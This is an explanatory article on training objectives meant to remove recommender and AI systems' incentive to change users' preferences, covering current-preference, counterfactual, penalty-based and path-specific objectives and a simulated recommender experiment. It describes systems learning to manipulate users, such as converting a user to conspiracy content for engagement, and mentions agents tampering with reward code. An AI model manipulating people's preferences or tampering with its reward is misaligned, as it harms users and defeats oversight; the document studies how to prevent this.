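# How objectives against manipulation depend on models of human preference change

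## What the objectives are and what they need to know about people

Objectives against manipulation are training goals that aim to remove an AI system's incentive to change what people want. This incentive arises because many systems learn from people's reactions. A video service logs clicks and viewing time, and a chatbot company collects ratings of the chatbot's answers. Developers turn these signals into a reward, a number that measures how well the system did, and train the system to maximize it.

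Training objectives usually treat a person's preferences as fixed, but tastes and opinions change over time, partly because of what the system shows people. A system can therefore score well either by finding what a person likes or by making the person easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences produce more engagement than others. More content may exist for them, and a strong taste for one kind of material can draw more clicks than a lukewarm interest. Even if nobody intends the manipulation, a training procedure that searches for whatever raises long-run engagement will favour behaviour that shifts people towards those preferences, provided such behaviour exists and the training finds it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much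 this happens on real platforms.

One proposed remedy scores the system by the preferences the person has at the start, and another by the preferences the person would have had without the system. A third keeps the ordinary reward but subtracts a penalty for the preference change the system causes. All of them depend on a model of what people want and how that changes, so an error in the model becomes an error in what the objective rewards.

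### A decision process in which the person changes

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome, and here it represents what a person wants. The standard formalism for training by reward, the Markov decision process, has one reward function that stays fixed while the state of the world changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a time index to the reward function's parameters, which separates the function the designer intended from the one in operation at a given moment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) similarly lets the reward function that represents a person's preferences vary over time.

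Carroll and colleagues use θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how that person judges an outcome, including tastes, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R(a; θ), which gives the value of action a as judged by someone in condition θ. The full notation also includes the state of the outside world, which doesn't matter in the example below. A transition rule gives the probability of moving from one θ to another, depending on what the system does. They call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

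A person's preferences, θ, are a hidden state. A platform sees only the items on offer and the item the person picked, so inferring preferences requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences at one moment produce their observed choices. Forecasting preferences requires a preference-dynamics model, which predicts how they change in response to what the person experiences, including the system's own actions. Defining the change a system causes also requires a baseline policy for comparison, such as doing nothing or recommending at random. The induced preference shift is the difference between a person's preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline policy.

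The running example in the 2024 paper is about a user called Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. Showing it makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. With his original outlook, Bob values seeing the content at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he values it at 100 a step. One can take the values for doing nothing from a second example, about an AI personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

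| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original preferences | −100 | 10 |
| Bob after conversion | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system's reward at each step reflects how Bob feels at the time. Its objective is then the sum over steps of R(aₜ; θₜ), where θₜ is the condition Bob is actually in at step t. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 100. Showing the content every time earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each of the remaining nine, for a total of 800. Over two steps, showing the content earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, but over three steps, showing the content earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. A system has an incentive to influence a person when changing that person's preferences raises its score under its objective. In Bob's case, the incentive exists for horizons of three steps or more.

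Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a class of simple settings, in which a person has two possible conditions, nothing happens by chance and the change is irreversible. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, since doing nothing restores him, but the arithmetic is similar. Having systems look only one step ahead fails too, because clickbait brings reward immediately, while the loss of trust it causes shows up only over a longer horizon.

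### Three ways of scoring Bob

A current-preference objective scores all future outcomes by the preferences the person has at the start:

Σₜ R(aₜ; θ₀)

As with the other formulas here, the system maximizes the expected value of this sum, which doesn't include the converted Bob's later enthusiasm. The original Bob rates ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000 and ten steps of nothing at 100, so the system leaves him alone.

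The best policy under this objective depends on when Bob's preferences are recorded. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, constant conspiracy content scores 1,000 and restraint scores −1,000. If he later drifts back to his old views by chance, the best policy is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The objective also doesn't reliably keep people as they are, because achieving what someone wants today may require turning him into a person who dislikes it. For example, an assistant might steer a would-be poet into a life of writing that he then hates.

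A counterfactual objective scores outcomes by the preferences the person would have had under some other policy, usually the baseline:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | baseline) · R(aₜ; θ)

The preferences a person has in each possible condition count in proportion to how likely the person would have been to be in that condition at that step under the baseline. If Bob starts out unconverted and the baseline is doing nothing, he would have stayed unconverted, and the sums are the same as before. If he starts out converted, he would have returned to his original preferences by the second step. His converted preferences therefore determine the score for only the first step, and his original preferences determine it for the other nine. The best plan is now to show the content once and then stop, which scores 100 + 90 = 190 and avoids the lock-in.

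That holds if the system plans only once. Many systems replan at every step, using the person's preferences at that time. Carroll and colleagues find that the best policy for a converted Bob is then to keep showing him the content forever. Each new plan judges the present step one last time by the converted Bob's preferences, so the system shows him the content, which keeps him converted for the next plan.

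The choice of baseline matters at least as much. In the recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender. A crude version of this baseline for Bob would toss a coin at each step between conspiracy content and nothing. From the second step on, Bob would be a conspiracy theorist half the time under this baseline. Showing the content then scores 0 on average and doing nothing scores −45, so the counterfactual objective now favours showing it. A real catalogue has thousands of items, and a random draw would convert Bob far less often. On these payoffs, the objective favours conspiracy content only when the baseline would have him converted more than about 35 per cent of the time. Still, "what he would have wanted without us" is undefined until somebody specifies what happens in place of the system. Another example in the 2024 paper uses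 ordinary news to stand for doing nothing, a choice the paper acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

A penalty-based objective keeps the reward as the person experiences it and subtracts a cost for the preference change that the policy is predicted to cause:

Σₜ R(aₜ; θₜ) − λ · Σₜ D(θₜ under the policy, θₜ under the baseline)

D is a distance between two sets of preferences, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. The simplest distance for Bob counts the steps at which he is a conspiracy theorist but would not have been one under the baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, constant conspiracy content produces nine such steps. At λ = 100, that policy scores 800 − 900 = −100, while doing nothing scores 100. Doing nothing scores higher for any λ above about 78.

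Using a different distance changes what λ means. The recommender paper takes the items a person chose under the policy and compares how much the changed person values them with how much the baseline person would have. By that measure, the conspiracy policy is 1,800 from the baseline, because the changed Bob values it at 800 and the original Bob would value it at −1,000. A λ of one half then has the effect that a λ of 100 had before. Subtracting this distance is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the person's actual valuation, with weight 1 − λ, and the baseline person's, with weight λ, so the penalty-based and counterfactual families overlap more than their descriptions suggest.

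As λ increases without limit, the penalty becomes a ban on any induced shift. Carroll and colleagues test such a ban as a separate objective, and in most of their examples the only policy the ban allows is to do nothing.

The personal trainer example shows the drawback of this. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and a system can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values the nudge at −100. Once energized, she values nudges at 100, even those given when she is tired. These payoffs are the same as Bob's, so with inaction as the baseline and λ at 100, the system leaves her on the couch under all three objectives, for the same reason it leaves Bob alone. Many people would approve of leaving Bob alone but regret leaving Diana on the couch. No formula that uses only these payoffs and transitions can distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues reach this conclusion while assuming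 that everyone's reward functions and their dynamics are known, so a better model of preference dynamics would not remove the need for someone to judge which changes are legitimate.

### A penalty that rests on a bad forecast

In practice the dynamics are not known, so the penalty is only as accurate as the forecast used to compute it. The calculation above, with ten steps and λ = 100, assumed a model that predicts Bob's conversion with certainty. Suppose the system's model instead gives a one in ten chance that the first conspiracy video converts him and a nine in ten chance that nothing ever will. The predicted shift falls from 9 steps to 0.9, and the penalty from 900 to 90. The real Bob still converts, and his reactions still contribute 800. Showing him conspiracy videos therefore scores 710, against 100 for restraint, so the system shows them.

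This failure depends on where the reward comes from. If the same mistaken model also supplied the reward, as it would when a developer trains the system entirely on simulated users, it would predict that Bob would almost certainly hate every video. Constant conspiracy content would have an expected reward of 0.1 × 800 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −820, so the system would leave him alone even without a penalty. The danger arises when the reward comes from real people and the penalty comes from a model. A platform could easily end up with this combination because it can log people's reactions but not their preferences.

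The designer could raise the penalty weight λ to make up for changes that the model underestimates, but this would also increase the penalty on harmless actions whose effects the model overestimates. To deter the policy under the mistaken model, λ has to exceed about 778, ten times the earlier threshold. Suppose cookery videos are worth 20 a step to Bob and change nothing about him, while the model wrongly gives them a 2% chance of converting him. Over ten steps, he gains 100 more from the videos than if the system did nothing. He still gets them at λ = 100, where the mistaken penalty is 18, but not at λ = 800, where the penalty rises to 144 and exceeds the gain.

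### Predicting what people do and representing what they want

Testing whether a model of human preference change predicts behaviour is useful, but it isn't enough to validate the model, because models that predict the same behaviour can imply different preferences.

The recommender paper's simulations use the usual choice model, in which a person picks an item with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how consistently choices follow values. Say Bob chooses a conspiracy video over a cookery video 73 times in 100. The conspiracy video is then worth 1 more to him than the cookery video if β = 1, but only 0.5 more if β = 2. Both combinations fit his clicks equally well. The size of Bob's preference is therefore identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely, only if β is known from another source.

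A further gap is that a model can predict a person's choices perfectly and still leave open whether a system has a reason to manipulate them. An example in the appendix of the 2024 paper shows this. A person starts in a condition where doing nothing is worth 5 and influence is worth 0. Influence moves the person to a condition where doing nothing is worth 25 and influence is worth 20. In both conditions the person prefers to be left alone, by the same margin of 5. A system that maximizes reward as experienced will still influence the person at every step but the last, because everything scores 20 higher in the second condition. Under the choice model above, only differences in value affect choices, so subtracting 20 from both values in the second condition would leave every predicted choice the same but remove the incentive to influence.

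This affects the three families to different degrees. A current-preference objective uses one reward function throughout, so adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Added constants also cancel out of a counterfactual objective, but it needs comparable scales across conditions whenever the baseline leaves it uncertain which condition the person would be in. The penalty-based objective in the form given here adds up rewards from before and after a change, so it needs both the constants and the scales to be comparable.

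A change in behaviour can have several causes. If Bob clicks on more conspiracy videos this month, his tastes may have changed, he may have come to believe something false, or the service may have stopped offering him much else. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning reward functions fail to separate such causes. For example, a method that assumes competent play can conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. This is why they use the term "cognitive states" instead of "preferences". Someone who declines a second breakfast has not really acquired new values, but a model that infers preferences directly from choices would record a shift, and an objective based on that model would penalize the system for serving the first breakfast.

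### What each family has to know

Carroll and colleagues sketch how one might learn the missing pieces by grouping people who are in the same condition, learning one reward function for each group, and using records of people over time to estimate how they move between conditions. The sketch assumes that different people can share a condition, that change follows the same rules in everyone, that the records show which condition each person was in, and that they cover all the relevant transitions. The recommender paper doesn't assume that records show a person's condition. It infers preferences from the user's history instead, but it has to assume the choice model. If change follows different rules in different people, a model with one shared rule is misspecified, meaning it cannot match the real process however much data it is given.

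In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe three ways to estimate the preferences a person would have had. The most principled, in their view, is to simulate the person under a trusted default policy, which requires a good simulation of the whole system. A designer who lacks one can adopt a rule for how preferences tend to drift by themselves. The last resort is to freeze preferences at their recorded starting point, which they recommend only where one expects little change. The current-preference objective uses frozen preferences, so it needs relatively little data but relies on an assumption about how much people change. When effects extend over more than one step, even the most principled method requires assumptions that experiments cannot establish.

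In the table, "not for scoring" marks information that the formula leaves out but the system may still need. Bob only reacts, but in most applications the outcome also depends on what the person does next. For example, whether someone keeps to a diet in March depends on what she wants in March. A system that plans that far ahead has to forecast her preferences, even if it scores the result by her January preferences.

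| Family | Present preferences | Effect of the system's actions on preferences | Preferences under the baseline | Distance between preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-preference | Yes, including her judgement of situations she has not yet met | Not for scoring; needed to forecast what she will do | No | No |
| Counterfactual | Yes, as the starting point of the forecast | Not for scoring; needed to forecast what she will do | Yes, at every later step | No |
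| Penalty-based | Yes, as the starting point of both forecasts | Yes | Yes, unless the designer takes her starting preferences as the baseline | Yes, with a weight λ to match |

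## A recommender penalized for the preference shifts it causes

In their 2022 recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues aimed to use records that platforms already keep to make the two forecasts a penalty-based objective needs, one under the system's policy and one under the baseline. They tested the method on simulated users because a simulation is the only setting where a researcher can look up what a user really wants and compare it with the estimate.

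### From clicks to preferences

At each step, the recommender offers a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. A vector x describes the item, a vector uₜ describes the user's preferences at step t, and the product uₜ · x gives the item's value to the user, called engagement. The preferences are part of a larger hidden state, which also includes anything else that affects the user's later behaviour, such as expectations about what the feed will show. The next hidden state depends on the current one and on the slate.

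The preference-dynamics model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each possible uₜ₊₁. The choice model then uses this belief to assign a probability to each item on the next slate. Because the training data contain no preferences, the network is trained to give high probability to the items users picked. A network could predict clicks without estimating preferences, but then nothing inside it would correspond to what the user wants. The estimated preferences match the user's real ones only to the extent that the choice model is right.

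Carroll and colleagues assume that they know the choice model, and argue that some such assumption is almost necessary. Without it, one has to infer from clicks alone both how preferences change and how they produce clicks. The standard Baum–Welch algorithm can learn both together, but it assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and that the modeller knows how many dimensions it has. Neither assumption is likely to hold for people. Earlier simulations of preference shifts took the entire preference dynamics as given, which is a stronger assumption than knowing only the choice model.

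Even the right choice model may not reveal a user's preferences, since different beliefs about them can predict identical choices. Suppose Bob, the user from the earlier example, is about to choose between a conspiracy video and a cookery video. One belief is that he is indifferent between them, and another is that he is equally likely to be a committed conspiracy theorist or a committed sceptic. Both beliefs predict an even chance of either click, but only the second suggests that something may have happened to him. His later clicks would distinguish the two beliefs if his preferences stayed fixed, but the model is designed for preferences that change.

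Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief might be unidentifiable for this reason. This caused no trouble in their experiments, which they attribute to the restricted shape of the beliefs that the network can output. It probably also helped that all preference vectors in the experiments have length one, so preferences differ only in direction, not in strength. This removes the need to distinguish a strong preference from a weak one that the person follows more consistently.

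### Simulating a recommender that nobody has deployed

The method starts from a user's real history to forecast how a new policy would affect that user. The network gives a belief about the user's next preferences, the new policy picks a slate, and the choice model simulates the user's choice. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history, then repeats these steps until it reaches the chosen horizon. It averages many such runs to forecast the user's preferences at each step.

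The new policy may create histories unlike any in the logs, and the network then has to extrapolate. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs, which come from many different recommenders, will include a wide enough range of histories.

A forecast from the end of the log isn't enough to compute a penalty. If Bob has already converted by then, the forecast treats the converted Bob as the starting point and misses the damage. The method therefore also estimates what his preferences were before exposure, using what he did afterwards. A second network sees everything in the log except the first slate and choice, and learns to output a belief about initial preferences that predicts the first choice. The method then combines that belief with the evidence of the first choice itself:

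P(u₀ | all choices) ∝ P(first choice | first slate, u₀) · P(u₀ | later choices)

A third network starts from this estimate and simulates how the user would behave under a different policy. Nobody can observe what the same person would have done under another recommender, so this network learns by reconstructing what the person did under the actual one.

The reconstruction recovers initial preferences but not the rest of the initial hidden state. Two users with the same initial preferences but different expectations about their feeds would get the same forecast, even if their preferences would have developed differently. "Before exposure" also means before the first entry in the log. If a platform began keeping records after Bob had used it for a year, the reconstruction would recover the preferences he had after that year.

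### Two references for a safe shift

Carroll and colleagues name a few preference shifts that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalize distance from those. This spares them from having to define a harmful shift. The approach is deliberately conservative and will also penalize some harmless shifts that they didn't list.

The first reference is the user's initial preferences, u₀. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, since people's preferences also change without a recommender. Their second reference is the natural preference shift, which would ideally be how preferences develop in someone who can see and take in all the available content, without a recommender limiting what they see. No such person exists to collect data from, so Carroll and colleagues use the random-recommendation baseline instead.

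The distance is the one that came to 1,800 in Bob's case. Write r(u) for the value of a chosen item as judged by preferences u. The penalized objective is then

Σₜ [ r(uₜ) − ν₁ (r(uₜ) − r(u₀)) − ν₂ (r(uₜ) − r(uₜ under random recommendations)) ]

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the penalty weights. The experiments give equal weight to the three valuations that remain after collecting terms, which corresponds to setting both ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. The result is a plain average of the ordinary reward, a current-preference objective and a counterfactual objective. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets about what a preference shift costs. They wouldn't want to maximize closeness to u₀ alone, because that would favour a system that works to keep people from changing.

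### Users programmed to be movable

The test replaces real people with simulated users that follow rules the researchers wrote. A learned model of these users receives only the slates they are shown and the choices they make, and must infer everything else about them.

Preferences and items are directions on a circle, in steps of 10 degrees. An item's value is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the user's preferences, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. In a talk about the paper, Carroll and colleagues used the example of an axis from sensationalized news to dry journalism. Users' preferences start clustered around 130°.

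Users choose by the exponential rule from Bob's example, except that the consistency parameter β varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. With an evenly mixed slate, a user at 80° averages about 0.45 engagement per choice, and a user at 270° about 0.86. A recommender rewarded for engagement therefore gains by moving users from 130° to 270°, where they become more predictable, even though nothing in the simulation makes 270° better for them.

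The rule for how preferences change comes from an economics paper, *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview imagines acting on it, scores the outcome under both worldviews, and averages the scores, with weight w on her current worldview and 1 − w on the new one. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that sets these weights "mindset flexibility".

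In Bob's case, the theory compares keeping his outlook and avoiding conspiracy content, which scores 10, with converting and watching it, which scores 100(1 − w) − 100w. Converting scores higher only if w is below 0.45, so a more rigid Bob stays as he is. Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that, if w is close enough to 1, a person keeps any worldview that assigns its top-ranked action a higher value than every rival worldview assigns that action. They also show that a naive person, who expects each change of worldview to be the last, stops changing after a finite number of steps and never cycles between worldviews.

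Carroll and colleagues set w at 0.9, which makes their programmed users fairly rigid. A recommender can still shift these users' preferences because Carroll and colleagues add to the theory that users expect future feeds to exaggerate the current one. If a slate is 60% one type of item and 40% another, users expect about 77% and 23%. They then judge possible new preferences by how well these would suit the expected feed.

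Suppose Bob expects only conspiracy content. Staying as he is scores −100, and converting scores 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80. Converting now scores higher for any w below 1. The programmed users also choose their next preferences with some randomness, so a one-sided feed makes a shift more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The researchers generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. In half of them, the recommender picked at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, as the random baseline always does. The learned model therefore had plenty of training data similar to the baseline it needed to forecast. A commercial platform's logs would contain far fewer random feeds unless the company ran them on purpose.

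### How well the learned model predicted

On the validation histories, the network estimated users' next preferences about as accurately as an exact calculation using the true dynamics. It also reproduced how the whole population's preferences would drift under random recommendations. It was somewhat less accurate at estimating what individual users' preferences would have been under random recommendations, starting from their reconstructed initial preferences. The counterfactual part of the penalty depends on these individual estimates.

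Carroll and colleagues repeated the estimation with a misspecified choice model, in which β varied around the circle in the wrong way. The preference estimates stayed close to the exact calculation, but they got worse as the errors in β grew. The wrong model also predicted choices less well, so a platform could choose among candidate choice models by how well they predict clicks.

This is encouraging, but the wrong model differed from the right one only in its values of β. The test didn't include users who choose by some other rule, such as taking the first item they recognize. Comparing predictions also can't reveal that a choice model is wrong if it predicts clicks as well as the right one.

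### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on the programmed users by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize reward. Without a penalty, the recommender that planned over many steps moved users' preferences far from where they started and into one region of the circle. Its engagement was 7.49, but the items it chose were worth −0.08 by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The scores are low because an item loses value with distance around the circle from a user's preference. An item at 270° is worth −0.77 to someone at 130° and −0.98 to someone who has drifted to 80°, the peak towards which random recommendations move people.

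This policy's three scores add up to 6.33. An unpenalized recommender that looked only one step ahead caused the same kind of shift to a lesser degree, and its total was 9.69. The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's total to 16.05 and the one-step recommender's to 12.90, though Carroll and colleagues describe the penalized one-step system's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, because it pursues the penalized objective without planning ahead.

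Some of this improvement is expected, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize the total. But the result does show that training can find a policy in this environment that does well by all three valuations. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree, especially since the unpenalized one-step recommender achieved 5.71.

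The penalty's measure of distance from users' initial preferences can be negative, so it isn't a true distance. Under the penalized policy, the items were worth 5.28 to users by their preferences at the time and 6.21 by their initial preferences, which gives a distance of −0.93. The negative value works as a bonus, which a recommender can earn by showing people content that suits their initial preferences better than their present ones.

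### When the learned model does the scoring

A real platform couldn't compute any of these scores exactly. It would have to estimate them with the learned model, and it might also want to train the recommender in that model to avoid experimenting on people. Carroll and colleagues tried both with the long-horizon recommender. Each cell below gives the true score followed by the learned model's estimate.

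| Policy | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on programmed users | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on programmed users | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained in the learned model | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
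| Penalty, trained in the learned model | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

The strongest result for the method is the true total of 15.52 in the last row. That recommender trained entirely in the learned model, yet its total on the programmed users was within 4% of that of the recommender trained on them directly. The estimates also put both penalized policies well above both unpenalized ones, so a platform using them to choose between the two kinds would have chosen correctly. Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates preserve the relative ordering of the policies. They do, except that they reverse the two penalized policies, whose true totals differ by only 0.53.

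The learned model's errors are much less reassuring. It overestimated the totals of the two unpenalized policies, which shifted people most, by 2.58 and 3.81, and slightly underestimated those of the penalized ones. For the unpenalized policy trained on programmed users, it got the sign of both safe-shift scores wrong, so a rule that flagged policies with negative scores would have missed this one.

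The ranking stayed correct despite the learned model's errors because the true gaps were very large, at 9.72 for the pair trained on programmed users and 12.16 for the pair trained in the learned model. Platforms usually compare variants that differ far less. Even the true gap of 3.36 between the unpenalized one-step and long-horizon recommenders is smaller than the learned model's largest error.

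The model's good predictions on the validation data did not reveal this problem. The estimates probably went wrong because the unpenalized recommender leads people into histories that the logs rarely contain, whereas the validation histories came from the same mixture of policies as the training data. Exploitation of the model's errors can't explain the overestimate of 2.58, because that recommender never trained in the learned model. If a company used such noisy estimates to pick the best of many policies, it would add a further bias, because the chosen policy is likely to be one that the model overestimates.

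The ranking also depends on the source of the engagement figures. The learned model estimated the engagement of the unpenalized policy trained on programmed users at 5.58, but it was actually 7.49. A platform could measure engagement in a trial and take only the penalty from the model. With the experiment's weights, that policy would then score 7.49 − 2.61 = 4.88, and its penalized counterpart 5.28 − 0.46 = 4.82. The unpenalized policy would rank slightly higher, even though its true score on the same scale is 2.11 and the penalized policy's is 5.35.

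If the platform instead averaged measured engagement with the model's two safe-shift scores, it would get 3.61 and 4.91 and choose correctly. The two calculations are formally the same objective, but they give the same results only if every engagement figure comes from the same source.

### The missing test on real people

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that the results might not carry over to real users. A news item from CITRIS, a University of California research centre, nevertheless presented the work as revealing manipulation by certain recommender systems. The experiments show that manipulation can benefit a recommender under the dynamics the researchers wrote, but not how often it does so on real platforms.

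Searches found no later test of the method on real users published between 2023 and 2026. A mathematical analysis, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), cites the paper as an example of learning preferences from data. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) uses real records of people's interactions with books and checks whether its model's learned representations change when users switch categories. That check is also limited, because it compares the model with behaviour, and different preferences can produce the same behaviour.

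Live tests of recommenders mostly measure engagement. In a live test on YouTube, one component of a recommender trained by reinforcement learning raised watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the test didn't establish whether the recommender's influence on users' later states contributed to the gains. In a randomized experiment on another platform, described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary campaign meant to do social good left the platform more engaging afterwards. The evidence suggests that this happened because the recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted. A model trained on logs of such behaviour could wrongly attribute the effects of a changed feed to a change in users' preferences.

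The closest evidence from real people concerns a more basic question, whether preferences stay fixed while someone uses a recommender. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) paid online workers to read 50 comics from five series and rate their enjoyment of each comic from 1 to 9. They randomly assigned 40 people to a sequence that rotated through the series and 38 to one that showed ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if preferences were fixed, each series should have had about the same average rating in both groups.

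Enjoyment differed for three of the five series. The largest difference was 0.57 points, for liberal political cartoons, which people enjoyed more in rotation. This change appeared in under half an hour, though it may reflect boredom more than a lasting change of taste.

The average also obscured opposite reactions. People who read comics daily rated the liberal cartoons 0.66 points lower in rotation, while less frequent readers rated them 1.48 points higher. The same split appeared in all five series, although the groups were small, with 33 daily readers and 45 others. Carroll and colleagues' programmed users all change their preferences by the same rule, with the same w, so the simulation did not test whether the learned model could handle users who respond to the same feed in opposite ways.

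## An agent trained to ignore its effect on a person's preferences

In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the system's gain from changing people, instead of leaving it in place and subtracting a penalty. They train an agent only on the part of an action's effect that doesn't run through the person's preferences. The agent can still earn reward by showing people things they already like or by using less bandwidth, but it gets no reward for anything it gains by changing their tastes.

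This approach is a version of the counterfactual objective, because it judges outcomes by the preferences the person would have had after some default action. It adds a division of the world into a part the agent may try to influence and a part it may not.

### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Preferences are easy to harm in this way, and they are hard to write a reward for because the designer would first have to say which preferences are good. Market prices and the code that computes an agent's reward can be delicate for other reasons. The law may forbid a trading system from deliberately moving a price, and an agent that tampers with its reward code may escape any punishment for doing so. Everything else is robust state, which the agent may influence freely.

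Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box is both manipulable and stable. Pressing it in the right places opens it, but someone can fumble with it at random, or even use it as a mallet, without opening it. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that political beliefs may be similar, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. A single bad outcome from ordinary behaviour shows that a state is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

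### Cutting the path from action to preferences

The method uses a causal influence diagram, which draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, proved that in a diagram with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. In a recommender, one such chain runs from the recommendation through the user's preferences to clicks. If the designer deletes the arrow from recommendations to preferences, the incentive to control preferences disappears.

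Deleting the arrow from recommendations to preferences changes only the model that scores the agent. Real recommendations still affect people, and the designer has to fill in some value for the preferences in the model. Carey and colleagues explain this kind of substitution with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and by changing attendance. One can ask how students would do on the test if the lecture stayed offline but attendance was what it would have been with the lecture online.

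The path-specific objective combines two scenarios in the same way:

Σₜ R(aₜ, sₜ; z̄ₜ)

Here z̄ₜ is the preferences the person would have at step t if the agent had taken the default action, and sₜ is the robust state that follows the agent's actual action, given those preferences. Bob's example has no robust state, so in his case this objective is the same as the counterfactual objective.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but opens the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10.

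If we now treat the person's position as delicate, we score every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Barging and then taking the short path scores 0, because the short path still counts as blocked. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it. With these payoffs, barging first and then taking the long path would also score 1. The objective therefore gives the agent no reason to barge, and it gives the agent a reason not to barge only if the delay lowers the score.

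A designer could instead subtract 11 points for barging, which would bring the ordinary agent's total down to −1. This penalty works in this example, but training an agent to ignore its effect on preferences is meant for cases where nobody can say what the right penalty is.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step and so sometimes barges by accident. When that happens, it takes the short path. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 with the barging penalty included. They think this is often the right behaviour, because the agent uses a change it didn't seek. The same behaviour would be less welcome in Bob's case, where an agent that took an accidental conversion as given would produce reward lock-in.

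### Why experiments cannot measure the effect

To compute this score, a designer has to know how a person would respond if their preferences came from one scenario and everything else came from another. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when experiments can determine such an effect. It assumes the experimenter can set any variable in the diagram, which here would include people's preferences.

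Call an arrow blocked if the model cuts it and fills in the default value instead. The effect of an action on an outcome is not identifiable if there is a variable W with three properties:

- An unblocked path leads from the action to W.
- An unblocked path leads from W to the outcome.
- A blocked path also leads from W to the outcome.

If no such variable exists and the variables have no hidden common causes, the effect is identifiable. Avin and colleagues call W a "recanting witness" because on one path it must take the value it would have if the agent had taken the action, and on the other the value it would have if the agent had not. The 2022 paper's statement of this criterion seems to contain an extra "no" that reverses its meaning, although the paper's example is correct.

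With only one step, there is no recanting witness and the effect is identifiable. Over several steps, the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness. Suppose a recommendation affects how late Bob stays online. A late night affects his later clicks directly, because he sees more items, and indirectly, because long sessions change his tastes. The objective counts the direct effect and blocks the indirect one. Computing it therefore requires knowing both how late Bob stayed online after the recommendation and how late he would have stayed after the default, but only one of these can be observed on any given evening.

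Avin and colleagues prove the result with two models that agree on every possible experiment. Put in terms of a recommender, each model has three equally common kinds of user:

| | Stays late after the default | Stays late after the recommendation, model 1 | Stays late after the recommendation, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | Yes | No | Yes |
| User B | No | Yes | Yes |
| User C | No | Yes | No |

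In both models, a randomized trial shows a third of users staying late after the default and two thirds after the recommendation. The trial measures these averages but not how any individual would respond to each.

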